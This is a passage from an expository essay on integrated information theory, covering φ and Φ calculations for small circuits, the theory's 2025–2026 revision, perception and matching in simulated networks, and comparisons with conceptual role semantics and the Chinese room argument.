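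A and B together do not add a third, because their joint effect is just A's effect on B and B's effect on A. Treating these effects separately gives the same value as treating them together, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the pair has no effect beyond the two individual ones.

Relations come from overlaps. The cause and effect of A's distinction both concern B, in the same state, so the distinction is related to itself. This relation has a value of 0.76, and B's distinction has one like it. The two distinctions are not related to each other, because one concerns only B and the other only A. The whole cause-effect structure therefore has two distinctions and two relations, and adding up their values gives

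Φ ≈ 4 × 0.76 ≈ 3.05.

Φ is a sum over the whole structure, whereas φₛ is the loss from a single cut. The two can differ enormously because the number of possible components grows very fast with the number of units. A complex of *n* units can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 distinctions, and every group of distinctions can in principle have a relation. Two units allow three distinctions and seven relations, while six allow 63 distinctions and about 9 × 10¹⁸ relations, so nobody can do the full calculation for a brain.

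### The revision of 2025 and 2026

Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025), in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, proposed a new definition of intrinsic information that lowers the pair's score considerably. They consider a single unit that always keeps its present state. An experimenter can switch it on and off and see that it copies itself, but left alone, it has only one possible next state. They conclude that without alternatives, the unit cannot make a difference to itself.

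They therefore require a system to leave some alternatives open as well as to favour one. They call the first requirement differentiation and measure it by log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of the next state that the system specifies. For the pair, this is log₂(1/0.81), or about 0.30. Intrinsic information is now the smaller of this value and the value under the old definition, and φₛ cannot exceed it. The pair's φₛ falls from 1.37 to 0.30. The rules for distinctions and relations stay the same.

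Perfectly reliable copying would have given the pair the highest possible φₛ, 2, under the old rules, but it gives zero under the new ones. Tanabe calculates that the pair's φₛ is now highest, at about 0.75, when the reliability is about 0.77. Albantakis and colleagues had published two deterministic three-unit circuits with a φₛ of 2, and both would now score zero.

The revision seems awkward for the theory's account of the brain, since Albantakis and colleagues had counted evidence of nearly deterministic interactions between neurons in the cortex's favour. In the journal version, Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026) answer that alternatives can also come from the scale at which we describe a system. Many different arrangements of a system's smallest parts can underlie the same large-scale state, so its next large-scale state can be open even if the behaviour of those parts is almost fixed.

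*Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (2026) points out that, under the old definition, the loss from a cut could be greater than the intrinsic information it was supposed to be part of. The new definition also removes this oddity, but the main reason for the revision was conceptual, and no experiment prompted it. It is awkward for a theory of consciousness that such a change can switch its classification of a system from conscious to unconscious.

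### The feeling and the meaning

IIT's central claim is that an experience is identical to a cause-effect structure. In Albantakis and colleagues' version, the properties of the cause-effect structure that a complex specifies in its present state fully account for every property of the experience, "with no additional ingredients". The composition of the structure corresponds to the quality of the experience, or how it feels, and Φ corresponds to its quantity. They mean that the experience and the structure are one thing, which exists for itself as an experience and which an outsider can describe in terms of causes and effects.

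They add that the meaning of an experience is its feeling. If both claims are true, then meaning, feeling and cause-effect structure are the same thing. When Alice sees her house on fire, "house", "fire" and "danger" are parts of one large structure, each made up of many closely related distinctions. IIT calls such a part a Φ-fold. In IIT, the meaning of a Φ-fold does not depend on how it resembles other experiences, whereas some other theories define a meaning by its position in a space of similar and dissimilar meanings. The meaning also does not depend on what triggered the experience, so a fire in a dream can mean much the same as a real one.

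If nothing else is connected to the two copying units, they too have an experience, though an extremely slight one. Its whole meaning is the structure worked out above, which does not refer to light, edges or anything else outside the pair.

### How this differs from Shannon information

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi describe six differences between Shannon information and integrated information, and illustrate each with a small circuit. In these circuits, X, Y and Z are sources, and units A, B and C receive their signals.

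| Contrast | Circuit | Shannon information | Integrated information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlational or causal | X drives both A and B, which do not affect each other | A and B carry information about each other | None, because changing A does nothing to B |
| Extrinsic or intrinsic | X and Y send signals to A and B | Relates any source to any target, equally in both directions | Counts only what A and B do to themselves |
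| Generic or specific | The same units in different states | One figure covers all the states | "A on, B off" can have a different φₛ from "A off, B on" |
| Segregated or integrated | A separate channel from Z to C runs alongside the others | The amounts add up | A, B and C together have a φₛ of zero, though A and B can have some |
| Additive or definite | C joins A and B | Adding a unit never reduces the total | A and B can score higher than all three, and then only they form the complex |
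| Holistic or structured | Groups of units within A, B and C | The groups transmit nothing beyond what the whole transmits | Each group can add a distinction, and distinctions can add relations |

The pair of copying units illustrates the fourth contrast. Each connection is as reliable as the neuron that was right on 90% of trials, so it carries about 0.53 bits, and the pair's present state carries about 1.06 bits about its next state. If we rewire the units so that each copies itself instead of the other, with the same reliability, the present state still carries 1.06 bits about the next one. But we can now separate the units without losing anything, so the pair's φₛ falls to zero.

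Some of these contrasts are less sharp than they appear in the table. Shannon's formula works with probabilities from any source, so a scientist could apply it to the results of interventions. Information can also be easily defined for one particular signal instead of as an average over many, and IIT's own measure starts from a quantity of that kind. IIT mainly adds restrictions on which probabilities count and which units belong together. These restrictions yield an account of meaning only when combined with the identity.

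The identity also changes what communication requires. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi argue that Alice conveys a meaning to Bob only if her message triggers a structure in his brain similar to the one in hers. They imagine that whenever one person thinks and says "gnat", the other hears and thinks "tang", and every other word is replaced just as consistently. The communication is perfect by Shannon's measure, since each of one person's thoughts corresponds to exactly one of the other's, but the meanings are completely different according to IIT. Even in ordinary conversation the match is only approximate, because no two people's brains have exactly the same connections.

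### Why space feels extended

If an experience is a cause-effect structure, that structure should explain why the experience feels the way it does. The best-developed attempt at such an explanation is Andrew Haun and Tononi's 2019 account of space. The visual scene and our own bodies feel spread out, and Haun and Tononi try to say what this feeling consists of.

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi describe experienced space as a structure of "spots", which can be anywhere and of any size. They say the spots are related in four ways. The simplest is reflexivity, meaning that each spot overlaps with itself. One spot can also include another, as the whole sky includes the patch around the moon. Two spots are connected if they partly overlap, and connected spots can fuse into a larger one.

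An example from Albantakis and colleagues shows how overlapping effects can have this sort of structure. Take three units, a, b and c. Suppose first that the system has parts that affect each unit separately, and a part that affects all three jointly, but none that affects just two. There are then three relations, one between each single unit and the trio. This structure distinguishes the units and groups them, but doesn't order them.

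We can now add a part that affects a and b jointly and another that affects b and c jointly, but none that affects just a and c. The pairs "ab" and "bc" overlap at b, so they are connected. Both are included in "abc", and together they make it up. The overlaps now give ten relations between two effects, six among three effects and one among four. They also put b between a and c, although nobody has labelled the units' positions.

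Neurons in a grid could produce the same kind of structure on a much larger scale, because groups of neighbours share many inputs and outputs. Much of the back of the cortex has grid-like connections, and Haun and Tononi propose that these connections are why space feels extended. Their explanation does not require a separate signal for each location. On their account, a grid whose neurons are all silent could still support an experience of empty space.

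This improves on the claim that the visual cortex contains a map. An anatomist can see that neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the scene, but the cells have no access to the layout of the tissue. The relations that Haun and Tononi describe are overlaps between causes and effects, so they exist within the system. They are also harder to obtain than the structural similarities that Newman considered so easy to obtain, because nobody can create them by relabelling.

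The account is less successful at explaining why this structure feels like space in particular. Periods of time also include one another, overlap and join into longer periods. IIT's proponents treat the feeling of time as a separate problem, and presumably they need a different structure for it. Even then, Searle's question of why such a system should feel anything would remain. The account does predict, unusually, that changing the strength of the connections in the grid should distort experienced space even if the neurons go on firing exactly as before.

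### What follows for neural activity

According to IIT, a pattern of firing means nothing on its own. Albantakis and colleagues compare several networks of six units in the same state, with one unit on and five off, so a recording at that moment would look the same for each network. When the units form a ring in which each copies the one before, the whole ring is a complex, but its Φ is only 7.65. In their "specialised lattice", where each unit has its own mixture of connections to the others, the structure has 27 distinctions and more than 1.5 million relations, and Φ is 11,452.

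Two systems can also have the same probabilities for their next states and still differ in φₛ. Tanabe compares a ring of three units with a system in which two units copy each other and the third copies itself. If all the units are on and copy with the same reliability, each possible next state is equally probable in both systems, so only an intervention can reveal the difference between them. At a reliability of 0.75, the ring has a φₛ of about 0.49 by the revised rules, while the other system as a whole has a φₛ of zero.

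In IIT, silent neurons can contribute to meaning as much as active ones. In a five-unit example from Albantakis and colleagues, with three units on, the complex has 23 distinctions and a Φ of 22.26. If one of the active units, E, switches off but could still switch on, the complex keeps its five units and 23 distinctions, though some of the distinctions change and Φ is somewhat lower. If E is off and cannot switch on, the pattern of activity is the same, but the complex shrinks to four units, with 14 distinctions and a Φ of 3.35. IIT therefore predicts that disabling silent neurons in the relevant part of the brain would change what a person experiences, which experimenters can try to test.

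According to IIT, activity outside the main complex has no meaning for the person, so Zaeemzadeh and Tononi say that activity in the cerebellum and in the circuits that regulate blood pressure has none. IIT's proponents place the main complex mostly in the back of the cortex. They think the cerebellum cannot support a large complex because its circuits form many nearly separate modules. In their six-unit model of this arrangement, three weakly linked pairs form three small complexes instead of one large one. Small groups of cells in the cerebellum might likewise form complexes with trivial meanings, but these would not be part of the person's experience.

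Zaeemzadeh and Tononi reach the same conclusion about some activity in the cortex. Much of the prefrontal cortex may be too modular to contribute. In dreamless sleep, neurons in the back of the cortex keep firing, but their influence on one another breaks down and the complex disintegrates. In binocular rivalry, each eye sees a different picture, but the person is aware of only one at a time. Many neurons keep responding to the other picture. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi suggest that these neurons specify causes and effects that conflict with those of the complex as a whole, and so add nothing to its meaning.

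Since nobody can calculate φₛ for a real brain, all of these conclusions rest on anatomy, clinical evidence and the behaviour of very small models. The models also suggest that a small change in connections can move the border of a complex. After a slight change to the connections of the specialised lattice, four of its units have a φₛ of 0.27, while all six together have 0.15. The other two units then no longer belong to the complex, though they still interact with the four that do. IIT therefore seems to allow a neuron's activity to lose all its meaning for a person because of a similarly small change elsewhere, which is hard to believe.

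Suppose that Hubel and Wiesel's cat had been awake, and that the cell they recorded belonged to its main complex. The cell's change of state during the burst would have altered a whole Φ-fold, rather than just signalling "line". This Φ-fold would have been made up of all the distinctions to which the cell contributed, alone or with other cells, and their relations, and it would have been part of how the scene felt to the cat. The line on the screen set off the burst but would not have been part of this structure, so Mayner and colleagues need a separate account, based on what they call matching, of how such meanings come to fit the world.

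## How a stimulus triggers meaning, according to integrated information theory

IIT holds that the line on the screen is not part of what the cat's experience means, so its proponents have to explain why experiences fit the world so well. For example, someone who looks at a forest almost always experiences trees. Mayner and colleagues answer that a stimulus only triggers a meaning. It puts the brain into a certain state, and the brain's own connections determine what that state means. Evolution and learning have shaped those connections, so the meanings usually fit the surroundings.

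Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, give the example of seeing a friend's face. They argue that the light reaching the eye only triggers an experience, whereas the usual account is that the brain extracts information about the face from the light. In their view, everything in the experience, including that it is a face and a familiar one, comes from the structure of the brain. Without the feeling of familiarity, the experience would no longer mean "my friend".

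### How much of an experience a stimulus causes

Mayner and colleagues use "sensory interface" for the part of the environment that acts directly on a system, and "stimulus" for the state of that interface. Suppose that a stimulus occurs and a group of units then enters a certain state. Let p be the probability of that state given the stimulus, and q its average probability over all possible stimuli, each treated as equally likely. The triggering coefficient is

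t = log₂(p/q) / log₂(1/q),

or zero if the stimulus made the state less likely than average. It runs from 0, when the stimulus made no difference, to 1, when the stimulus was certain to produce the state.

Take the neuron that fires for 90% of vertical edges and 10% of horizontal ones. Its average probability of firing is 0.5, so when it fires at a vertical edge,

t = log₂(0.9/0.5) / log₂(1/0.5) ≈ 0.85.

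When it fires at a horizontal edge, the coefficient is zero. Unlike the 0.53 bits of Shannon information, these figures describe a single burst and do not depend on how often the experimenter shows each edge.

Different stimuli can each have a coefficient of 1 for the same state. For example, a cell that always fired for lines at a certain angle would score 1 for both the edge of a table and the shadow of a glass slide. The coefficient therefore measures how far a stimulus caused a state, not what the state is about.

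To find out how much of an experience is a perception, Mayner and colleagues multiply the φ of each distinction by its triggering coefficient. For a relation, they use the average coefficient of the distinctions it joins. They call the total perceptual richness. The two copying units from the previous section had two distinctions and two relations, each worth 0.76. If an outside stimulus had triggered A's state with a coefficient of 1 and B's with a coefficient of 0.5, the perceptual richness would be

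0.76 + 0.76 + 0.38 + 0.38 ≈ 2.29,

after rounding, out of a Φ of 3.05.

Perceptual richness can be close to zero for two reasons. The shadow of the slide reliably triggered the cell in Hubel and Wiesel's cat, but if the cat was unconscious, the cell had no large cause-effect structure to contribute to. A dreamer has such a structure, but outside stimuli trigger hardly any of it.

### Two model systems

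Mayner and colleagues built two small simulated networks, B1 and B2, to show the measures at work. Each has 13 units that can be on or off, arranged in three levels:

- At the bottom is a row of eight units, each of which copies one of the eight units in the sensory interface.
- Above the row are four detectors, each with inputs from five neighbouring units in the row.
- At the top is a single unit that comes on when any detector is on.

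Other connections run between neighbours in the row, from the top unit back down, and from each unit to itself. They tend to strengthen whatever state the stimulus has just produced.

The two systems differ only in which patterns turn their detectors on. Mayner and colleagues designed B1 to detect "segments", meaning two or three neighbouring units that are on with units that are off on either side. They designed B2 to detect "centred odds", meaning an odd number of units that are on in the middle of the five. With 1 for on and 0 for off, the detectors usually respond as follows:

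| Pattern in the five units | B1's detector | B2's detector |
|---|---|---|
| 01110 | On | On |
| 01100 or 00110 | On | Off |
| 00100 | Off | On |

They first examined B1 in what they call a "dreaming" condition, disconnected from the interface and with all 13 units off. They still found 115 distinctions and 54,432 relations, with a Φ of 404.44. In the bottom row, the causes and effects overlap in the way that Haun and Tononi think makes space feel extended.

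The true structure is probably far larger, because Mayner and colleagues sampled only some of the 8,191 possible groups of the 13 units and counted only relations among up to three distinctions. The full calculation was impractical. They also assumed that the system was irreducible and did not test whether its 13 units form a complex. If the units do not, then under IIT this structure has no meaning of its own. The later change to IIT's definition of intrinsic information makes the assumption less secure, because it lowers the scores of highly predictable systems, and B1's detectors respond to their preferred patterns with a probability of 0.99.

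Next they connected B1 to the interface and presented the stimulus 01110011. The row copied it, and the detector for the first five positions came on. The top unit also came on, with a triggering coefficient of 0.830. The coefficient's numerator, log₂(p/q), was 0.994. These figures imply that the top unit is on about 44% of the time across all 256 possible stimuli, but about 87% of the time after this one.

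The active detector contributed 8.88 to Φ, of which 8.79 came from relations. Many other groups of units affect this detector, so their effects overlap there. In IIT's terms, the meaning of the detector's activity lies almost entirely in how it relates to the rest of the system.

Mayner and colleagues interpret the triggered structure as the experience of a segment. The row provides its location, the detector its particular shape, and the top unit the general concept "segment". Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026) explain the idea behind this interpretation in *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*. They think every experienced object binds a particular arrangement of features to a general concept. For example, before we learn to read, an "s" is just a mark, but afterwards we experience it as an instance of the letter S. They describe their account of objects as still under development. For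 now, the main reason for calling B1's structure "segment" is that its designers know they built B1 to detect segments.

### The same activity with different meanings

B2 detects the pattern 00100 but B1 does not, and the pattern triggered a structure with more perceptual richness in B2. The more important comparison used 01110, which both systems detect. All 13 units were in the same states in B1 as in B2, yet the cause-effect structures differed. B1's active detector would also have come on for 01100, and B2's for 00100. IIT defines causes and effects by what units would do in every possible state, so these responses affect the structures even though neither pattern was present. Mayner and colleagues conclude that B1 interprets 01110 as a segment and B2 interprets it as a centred odd. In their view, every perception is an interpretation in this sense.

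This result follows from IIT's definitions, so it illustrates the theory rather than testing it. It also does not distinguish IIT from the correspondence view. Someone who plotted tuning curves for the two detectors would find that one responds to segments and the other to centred odds, and would also conclude that the same activity meant different things in the two detectors.

The two views would disagree about B1 if the wires from the interface were crossed, so that each unit in the row copied a different interface unit from before. The top unit would respond to scattered patterns instead of segments, so on the correspondence view its activity would no longer mean "segment". On IIT's view, whenever the 13 units were in the same state as before, the structure and its meaning would also be the same. The cat with lenses that rotate the image is a similar case.

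The static on an untuned television is an example of interpretation. Each dot is independent of the others, so the signal has no spatial pattern, but people cannot help seeing it as a flickering surface. Mayner and colleagues attribute this to the grid-like connections in the visual cortex.

### A segment that nothing generated

Mayner and colleagues then varied what produced the stimulus. In one simulated environment, a process often switches on three neighbouring interface units together, so when B1 responds to 01110, its percept corresponds to something in the environment. In another, every process switches on two neighbouring units, but two of these pairs sometimes overlap by one unit and form a run of three. A third environment is pure noise, in which a run of three occurs only by chance.

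In their example, B1 enters the same state in all three cases, so it has the same cause-effect structure and, according to IIT, the same experience with the same meaning. They say the percept represents a cause in the world only in the first environment, and conclude that meaning doesn't require representation.

It is debatable whether the other two percepts fail to represent anything. Three neighbouring interface units were on each time, so the percept was accurate if it was about that pattern, and mistaken only if it was about a single process that produced it. The cause-effect structure does not seem to determine which the percept was about. IIT's proponents can again treat this as a question about reference, but it is unclear whether the theory can explain what makes an experience mistaken.

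They suggest that acting on the environment would help. A system that could explore might discover that the apparent run of three was two overlapping pairs, and could then lose the concept it had no use for. This resembles Bickhard's view that an animal learns of its errors through the results of its own actions.

### Dreams

According to IIT, dreaming of a friend's face can have the same meaning as seeing it. Tononi and Boly use this to challenge other theories. They imagine a complete recording of a dreamer's brain over about 30 milliseconds, with the eyes closed and the body still. They ask what makes that activity mean "my friend's face" if the explanation cannot appeal to the past, the future or an observer.

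The challenge is serious for theories that identify meaning with a present correspondence, because there is no face in the room for the activity to correspond to. Teleosemantics can answer that the activity has the function of indicating that friend, but this answer relies on history, which the challenge does not allow. A teleosemanticist can fairly reject that restriction, since the ridges of a fingerprint do not determine whose print it is either.

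The same example also raises a difficulty for IIT. Suppose the friend has an identical twin whom the dreamer has never met. The feelings of seeing a face, of youth and of familiarity would suit either twin, yet the dream seems obviously to be about the friend. IIT's proponents would have to treat this as a matter of reference, as with Oscar's thoughts about water.

A dream and a perception might not have exactly the same structure, even if every unit inside the system were in the same state. When a system is awake, IIT calculates its structure with the sensory interface held in its current state. This affects how the units would respond, so a different input could give a slightly different structure. Mayner and colleagues do not compare a dream and a perception with matching unit states. Every unit is off in their dreaming example, while seven are on in the waking one.

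### Matching a system to its surroundings

The measures so far apply to one stimulus at a time. To assess a whole environment, Mayner and colleagues present a sequence of stimuli and collect all the distinctions and relations that the sequence triggers. They count each one once, at its highest perception value (its φ multiplied by its triggering coefficient). They call the sum of these values "perceptual differentiation".

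Suppose one stimulus triggers component *a* with a value of 3 and *b* with a value of 2, and the next triggers *b* with a value of 1 and *c* with a value of 4. The perceptual differentiation is 3 + 2 + 4 = 9. In a system without memory, showing the first stimulus again would add nothing to this total. A high total therefore requires stimuli that trigger rich structures that differ from one another.

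Matching compares this total with the result for random stimuli. If D is perceptual differentiation,

matching = average of [D(environment) − D(random)],

taken over whichever unbroken stretch of the sequence makes it largest. The choice of stretch matters because a long enough random sequence eventually includes every possible stimulus. Random input would then trigger everything the system could perceive, and no environment could do better.

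To test the measure, they exposed both systems to two environments. The segment environment mostly produced segments of two or three units, and the centred-odd environment mostly produced single units and segments of three. They ran 32 trials of four stimuli each for every combination of system and environment. B1 matched the segment environment better, while B2 matched the centred-odd environment better. This interaction between system and environment was strong (F(1,124) = 20.23, p < 0.001). Overall scores did not differ between the two systems or between the two environments.

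The result confirms that the measure works as intended. It is not evidence that anything has an experience, because Mayner and colleagues designed each system to respond to its own environment. The small p-value adds little, since they could have made it smaller by running more simulations.

Proponents of the theory think the same principle explains why a favourite film means more to us than the same film with its scenes out of order, and why static means even less. Successive frames of static differ more in Shannon's sense than successive frames of a film, but static triggers little beyond the experience of a flickering surface and perhaps the concept "noise". Researchers cannot calculate perceptual differentiation for a real brain, so they estimate it from how varied its recorded activity is.

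Matching measures how much meaning an environment triggers, not whether the meanings are the right ones. Suppose dogs gave someone the experience of seeing cats, and cats gave them the experience of seeing dogs. If the two animals were equally common, this person's experiences would be as rich and varied as anyone's, and their matching score would hardly change. Tononi and Boly accept that high matching does not guarantee accurate knowledge of the world. They say we need to study the environment itself to find out, for example, that a thing of a certain size and weight triggers the experience of a friend's face.

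Mayner and colleagues propose that adaptation keeps meanings matched to the surroundings. In their account, connections grow stronger during waking when outside events make neurons fire together. Some of these coincidences are accidental, and the brain's own activity produces many others. During sleep, when the brain is active but cut off from its surroundings, connections weaken again. Over many days and nights, connections strengthened by accident should fade, while those that the environment keeps reinforcing should survive.

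On this account, representation is a by-product. An experience may refer to trees because trees helped to shape the connections underlying it, but it would mean the same even without the trees. Other experiences, such as beauty, may have no single kind of external cause. Mayner and colleagues compare the fit between experience and world to an adaptation that works well enough, not to an accurate picture.

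A defender of teleosemantics could accept this whole account of learning and sleep, but would add that the history is part of what gives a state its meaning.

### What Alice can tell Bob

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi continue the story of Alice, who sees the house on fire and worries about her cat. She texts Bob, who reads the message and imagines the fire. By their account, several things have to go right for her meaning to reach him:

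1. Alice must be conscious, and the part of her cause-effect structure that constitutes "house on fire" must lead her to write the message.
2. The text must arrive without too many errors. This is the only step that Shannon's theory covers.
3. Bob must be conscious, and his brain must be able to support a similar structure.
4. The text must actually trigger that structure in him.

If the network is down, Alice's text does not reach Bob. If he cannot read her language, the text arrives intact but triggers little more than the experience of letters on a screen. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi think that no meaning would pass between two computer programs exchanging the same words without error, because ordinary computers are not, in their view, conscious to any significant degree.

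B1 and B2 show why the match can only be approximate. Even if B1 could send B2 a complete list of which of its units were on, and B2 then entered exactly the same state, the meaning would change because B2's detectors have different causal powers. Alice and Bob, whose connections also differ, have a milder version of the same problem. Tononi and Boly suggest that people can reduce the difference by living in the same environment and learning the same things, which makes their brains more alike. They also define a good translation as one that triggers a structure in the reader similar to the writer's. In principle, the similarity of the two structures would measure how much meaning was conveyed.

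This is a plausible description of what it takes to share an experience, but people often want something else from a message. Alice's text succeeds if Bob calls the fire brigade and sends it to the right address, however faint or different his mental picture of the flames. It fails if he pictures the fire exactly as she saw it but thinks she means the house next door, which looks the same. To tell these cases apart, we need to know which house each of them has in mind, and we can't work that out from how similar their experiences are.

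## Meaning as computation, and systems that do the same thing but differ inside

According to Zaeemzadeh and Tononi, two computer programs discussing a house fire would convey no meaning to each other, even if their conversation made sense. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists would disagree because they think a state's meaning depends on what it does within its own system. On this view, a program's "fire" state may mean what Alice's thought of fire means if it leads to a "danger" state and then to a call to the fire brigade, much as her thought does.

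The best-known theory of this kind is conceptual role semantics, which holds that a representation gets its content from its role in inference within a network of representations (Negro 2023, *Consciousness and Content from the Perspective of the Integrated Information Theory*).

### Roles and similarities

Logic provides the clearest example. According to *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, a mental symbol AND means "and" if accepting both P and Q leads to accepting "P AND Q", and accepting "P AND Q" leads to accepting P and to accepting Q. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* treats ordinary concepts the same way. Part of having the concept of a vixen is being ready to infer that a female fox is a vixen and that a vixen is a mammal.

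In *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, Block (1997) includes in a thought's role both its actual effects and those it would have had if the stimuli or the thinker's other states had been different. A burst in the cat's visual cortex could therefore have its usual role even when it leads to nothing, because of the effects it would have had if the cat had been hunting.

Whether content of this kind is internally fixed depends on whether the roles extend outside the head. If they include only links between states inside the head, Oscar and his twin on Twin Earth share all of them, and Swampman shares all of Davidson's. The content fixed by these roles would be the "narrow" content that some philosophers attribute to both twins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content*, defenders of narrow content have to argue that it exists, because many philosophers accept arguments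 like Putnam's that ordinary content is not narrow.

In a passage from the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, Gilbert Harman, one of the theory's founders, argues that the roles must extend into the world rather than being purely internal. For Harman, the role of Oscar's word "water" includes Oscar's dealings with H₂O. A compromise, the "two-factor" version, combines an internal role with a separate relation to the world, so the meaning of "water" is partly the same for both men.

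In a related view, meaning is a position in a space of similarities. Orange, for example, lies between red and yellow and far from blue, and on this view that position is enough to make an experience one of orange. If the similarities are between patterns of activity that the brain could produce, a duplicate of the brain would have the same similarities, so this kind of meaning would also be fixed internally.

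Neither view is IIT's, and Zaeemzadeh and Tononi classify both as extrinsic. The label doesn't fit well, because internal roles and similarities don't depend on the system's surroundings or past. If Chalmers is right about computation, they don't depend on an observer either. However, these roles and similarities can exist in a system that feels nothing.

### Swapping meanings without changing relations

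A network of roles resembles a dictionary in a language we don't know. Every entry explains a word using other words, so we could learn the whole book without finding out what any of them meant. The worry becomes more precise if we can swap some of the meanings without changing any of the relations.

This can happen even with AND. Take an electronic gate that outputs 7 volts when both its inputs are at 7 volts, and 4 volts otherwise. The gate computes "and" if 7 volts stands for "true", but it computes "or" if 4 volts does, because its output is then true whenever at least one input is true. The gate's behaviour fits both readings equally well. Conceptual role semantics can settle which is right because it defines AND by what the thinker *accepts*, and people act on what they accept but not on what they reject. This answer relies on connecting the symbols to action, so the relations among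 the symbols were not enough by themselves.

Similarity spaces have the same problem. Suppose that red, yellow, green and blue were evenly spaced around a circle. Of the 24 ways to assign the colours to the four positions, eight preserve every distance, because we can rotate the circle to any of four positions and also flip it over. Someone whose experiences of red and green were swapped would then have exactly the same similarities between colours as everyone else. Real colours are less regular. For instance, the strongest yellows are much lighter than the strongest blues, so a swap of yellow and blue might be detectable. But a theory that relies on such irregularities works only if there are enough of them to rule out every swap.

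Zaeemzadeh and Tononi give an extreme case, "gnat" and "tang", in which a consistent mapping connects two people whose meanings are completely different. They allow that such a mapping might rotate one person's semantic space onto the other's, but say the meanings would still differ because in IIT each meaning has its own structure. A similarity space treats meanings as points, which have no internal structure to compare.

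This is an advantage, but IIT does not entirely avoid the problem of symmetry. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, say that any comparison of two cause-effect structures should ignore how we label the units. If a perfectly mirror-symmetrical grid of neurons had a patch of activity first on the left and later in the matching place on the right, the two structures would differ only in their labels. IIT therefore seems to imply that the two experiences would feel exactly alike. Its proponents could accept this, or they could answer that no brain is perfectly symmetrical, which relies on irregularities just as the defence of colour space did.

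### What a network's own connections reveal

Experiments can help show how far irregular relations determine what a unit stands for. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tested this on small artificial networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. Each network had 784 input units (one per pixel), two middle layers of 50 units each, and ten output units (one per digit). Lässig shuffled the output units and tried to identify the digit each one stood for using only the network's connections.

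The method was as follows:

1. For every pair of output units, measure how similar their incoming connections are.
2. Average these similarities over five networks whose output units have known labels, to make a reference pattern.
3. Take a new network and try all 3,628,800 possible ways of assigning the ten digits to its output units.
4. Choose the assignment that brings its similarities closest to the reference pattern.

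This method identified 12% of the units correctly in untrained networks, close to the 10% expected by chance, and 38% in networks trained in the standard way. It identified all of them in networks trained with "dropout", which randomly switches off some units during training (here 20% of those in the middle layers). The two kinds of trained network recognised digits about equally well, so networks with similar performance can differ greatly in how clearly their internal relations identify a digit.

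When Lässig used only two of the output units, accuracy fell to exactly 50%, which is chance. Two units have only one similarity between them, and it stays the same if they are swapped. This is the simplest case of the symmetry problem. Accuracy rose steadily with more units, because each one added relations that an incorrect assignment would have to match.

Lässig also trained a decoder to estimate an input unit's distance from the centre of the image using only the network's connections. The decoder accounted for 84% of the variation in distance in networks with standard training and 70% in those with dropout. This suggests that connections can carry spatial information without anyone labelling the units, as Haun and Tononi's account of space requires. But a pixel on the far left is as far from the centre as one on the far right, so the test didn't show whether the connections distinguish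 left from right.

The procedure needed outside help to get its perfect score, so the score doesn't mean that the networks' relations alone fix what their units stand for. Somebody had to label the reference networks, and the only candidates were the ten digits. Ten perfumes with the same pattern of similarities would fit just as well. Lässig acknowledges that the result depends on this kind of context, but suggests that a decoder might infer the context too. In support, another decoder could tell with 99.8% accuracy whether a dropout network had learned digits or pictures of clothing. But it was choosing between two known possibilities, which is much easier than recovering a network's subject matter with no candidates supplied.

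Lässig argues that such decoders discover structure that is already in the network, whereas the rule for reading a string of bits as a picture is an arbitrary convention. This seems right, because the structure exists without the decoder and rules out many assignments that would be possible for a string of bits. But this doesn't explain why the structure is about digits. An obvious explanation is that images of digits shaped it.

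### The Chinese room

Searle's Chinese room argument (1980) is meant to show that running the right program is not enough for understanding. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to choose which characters to send back, recognising characters only by their shapes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. A computer running the same program would do nothing that he doesn't do, so Searle concludes that it would not understand Chinese either.

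The "systems reply" is that Searle is only one part of a larger system, which includes the book and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and do all the work in his head, and that he still wouldn't understand Chinese even though he contained the whole system. A defender can say that his head would then contain two minds, one of which understands Chinese. This sounds odd, but the second mind could exist without Searle noticing it. IIT does give a reason to reject a second mind that depends on some of the same neurons as Searle's own, because the theory's exclusion requirement does not allow two complexes to overlap.

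In the "robot reply", the program runs in a robot with cameras and arms, so its symbol for "hamburger" has some connection with hamburgers. This is close to what Harman's version of conceptual role semantics requires. Searle answered that the camera's signals would reach him in the room as more meaningless characters, and that he would not know his answers were moving an arm. He also pointed out, correctly, that anyone who makes this reply concedes that computation alone is not enough. His first answer has the same weakness as before, because it assumes that the man inside the robot would understand whatever the robot understood.

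Some functionalists now accept part of Searle's conclusion. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, agree that following formal rules does not by itself produce understanding. They think that the system's internal organisation matters, and that an ordinary man with a book probably has the wrong kind. But they say that if the whole room had the same relevant organisation as a person who understands Chinese, Searle would have to explain what was still missing.

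Zaeemzadeh and Tononi see the Chinese room argument as close to their own view, because it shows that a system could perform all kinds of functions without anybody experiencing what they mean. Negro suggests that IIT can also answer Searle's objection that meaning never comes from manipulating symbols, since the information in IIT exists for the system itself. Neither this suggestion nor Koch and Tononi's reply to Searle explains why a structure of causes and effects should count as a meaning.

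### Unfolding a network

The man in the room differs from a Chinese speaker in so many ways that our intuitions about him are hard to interpret. A more useful comparison is between two systems that are functionally equivalent, meaning they give the same outputs for the same inputs, but have a specific difference inside. Conceptual role semantics may treat such systems alike, depending on whether the difference affects the roles of their states, while IIT can treat them as completely different.

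Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, turn this into an objection to IIT. They distinguish recurrent networks, in which signals can travel in loops, from feedforward networks, in which signals travel in only one direction. Like the one-way photodiode, feedforward networks have no integrated information.

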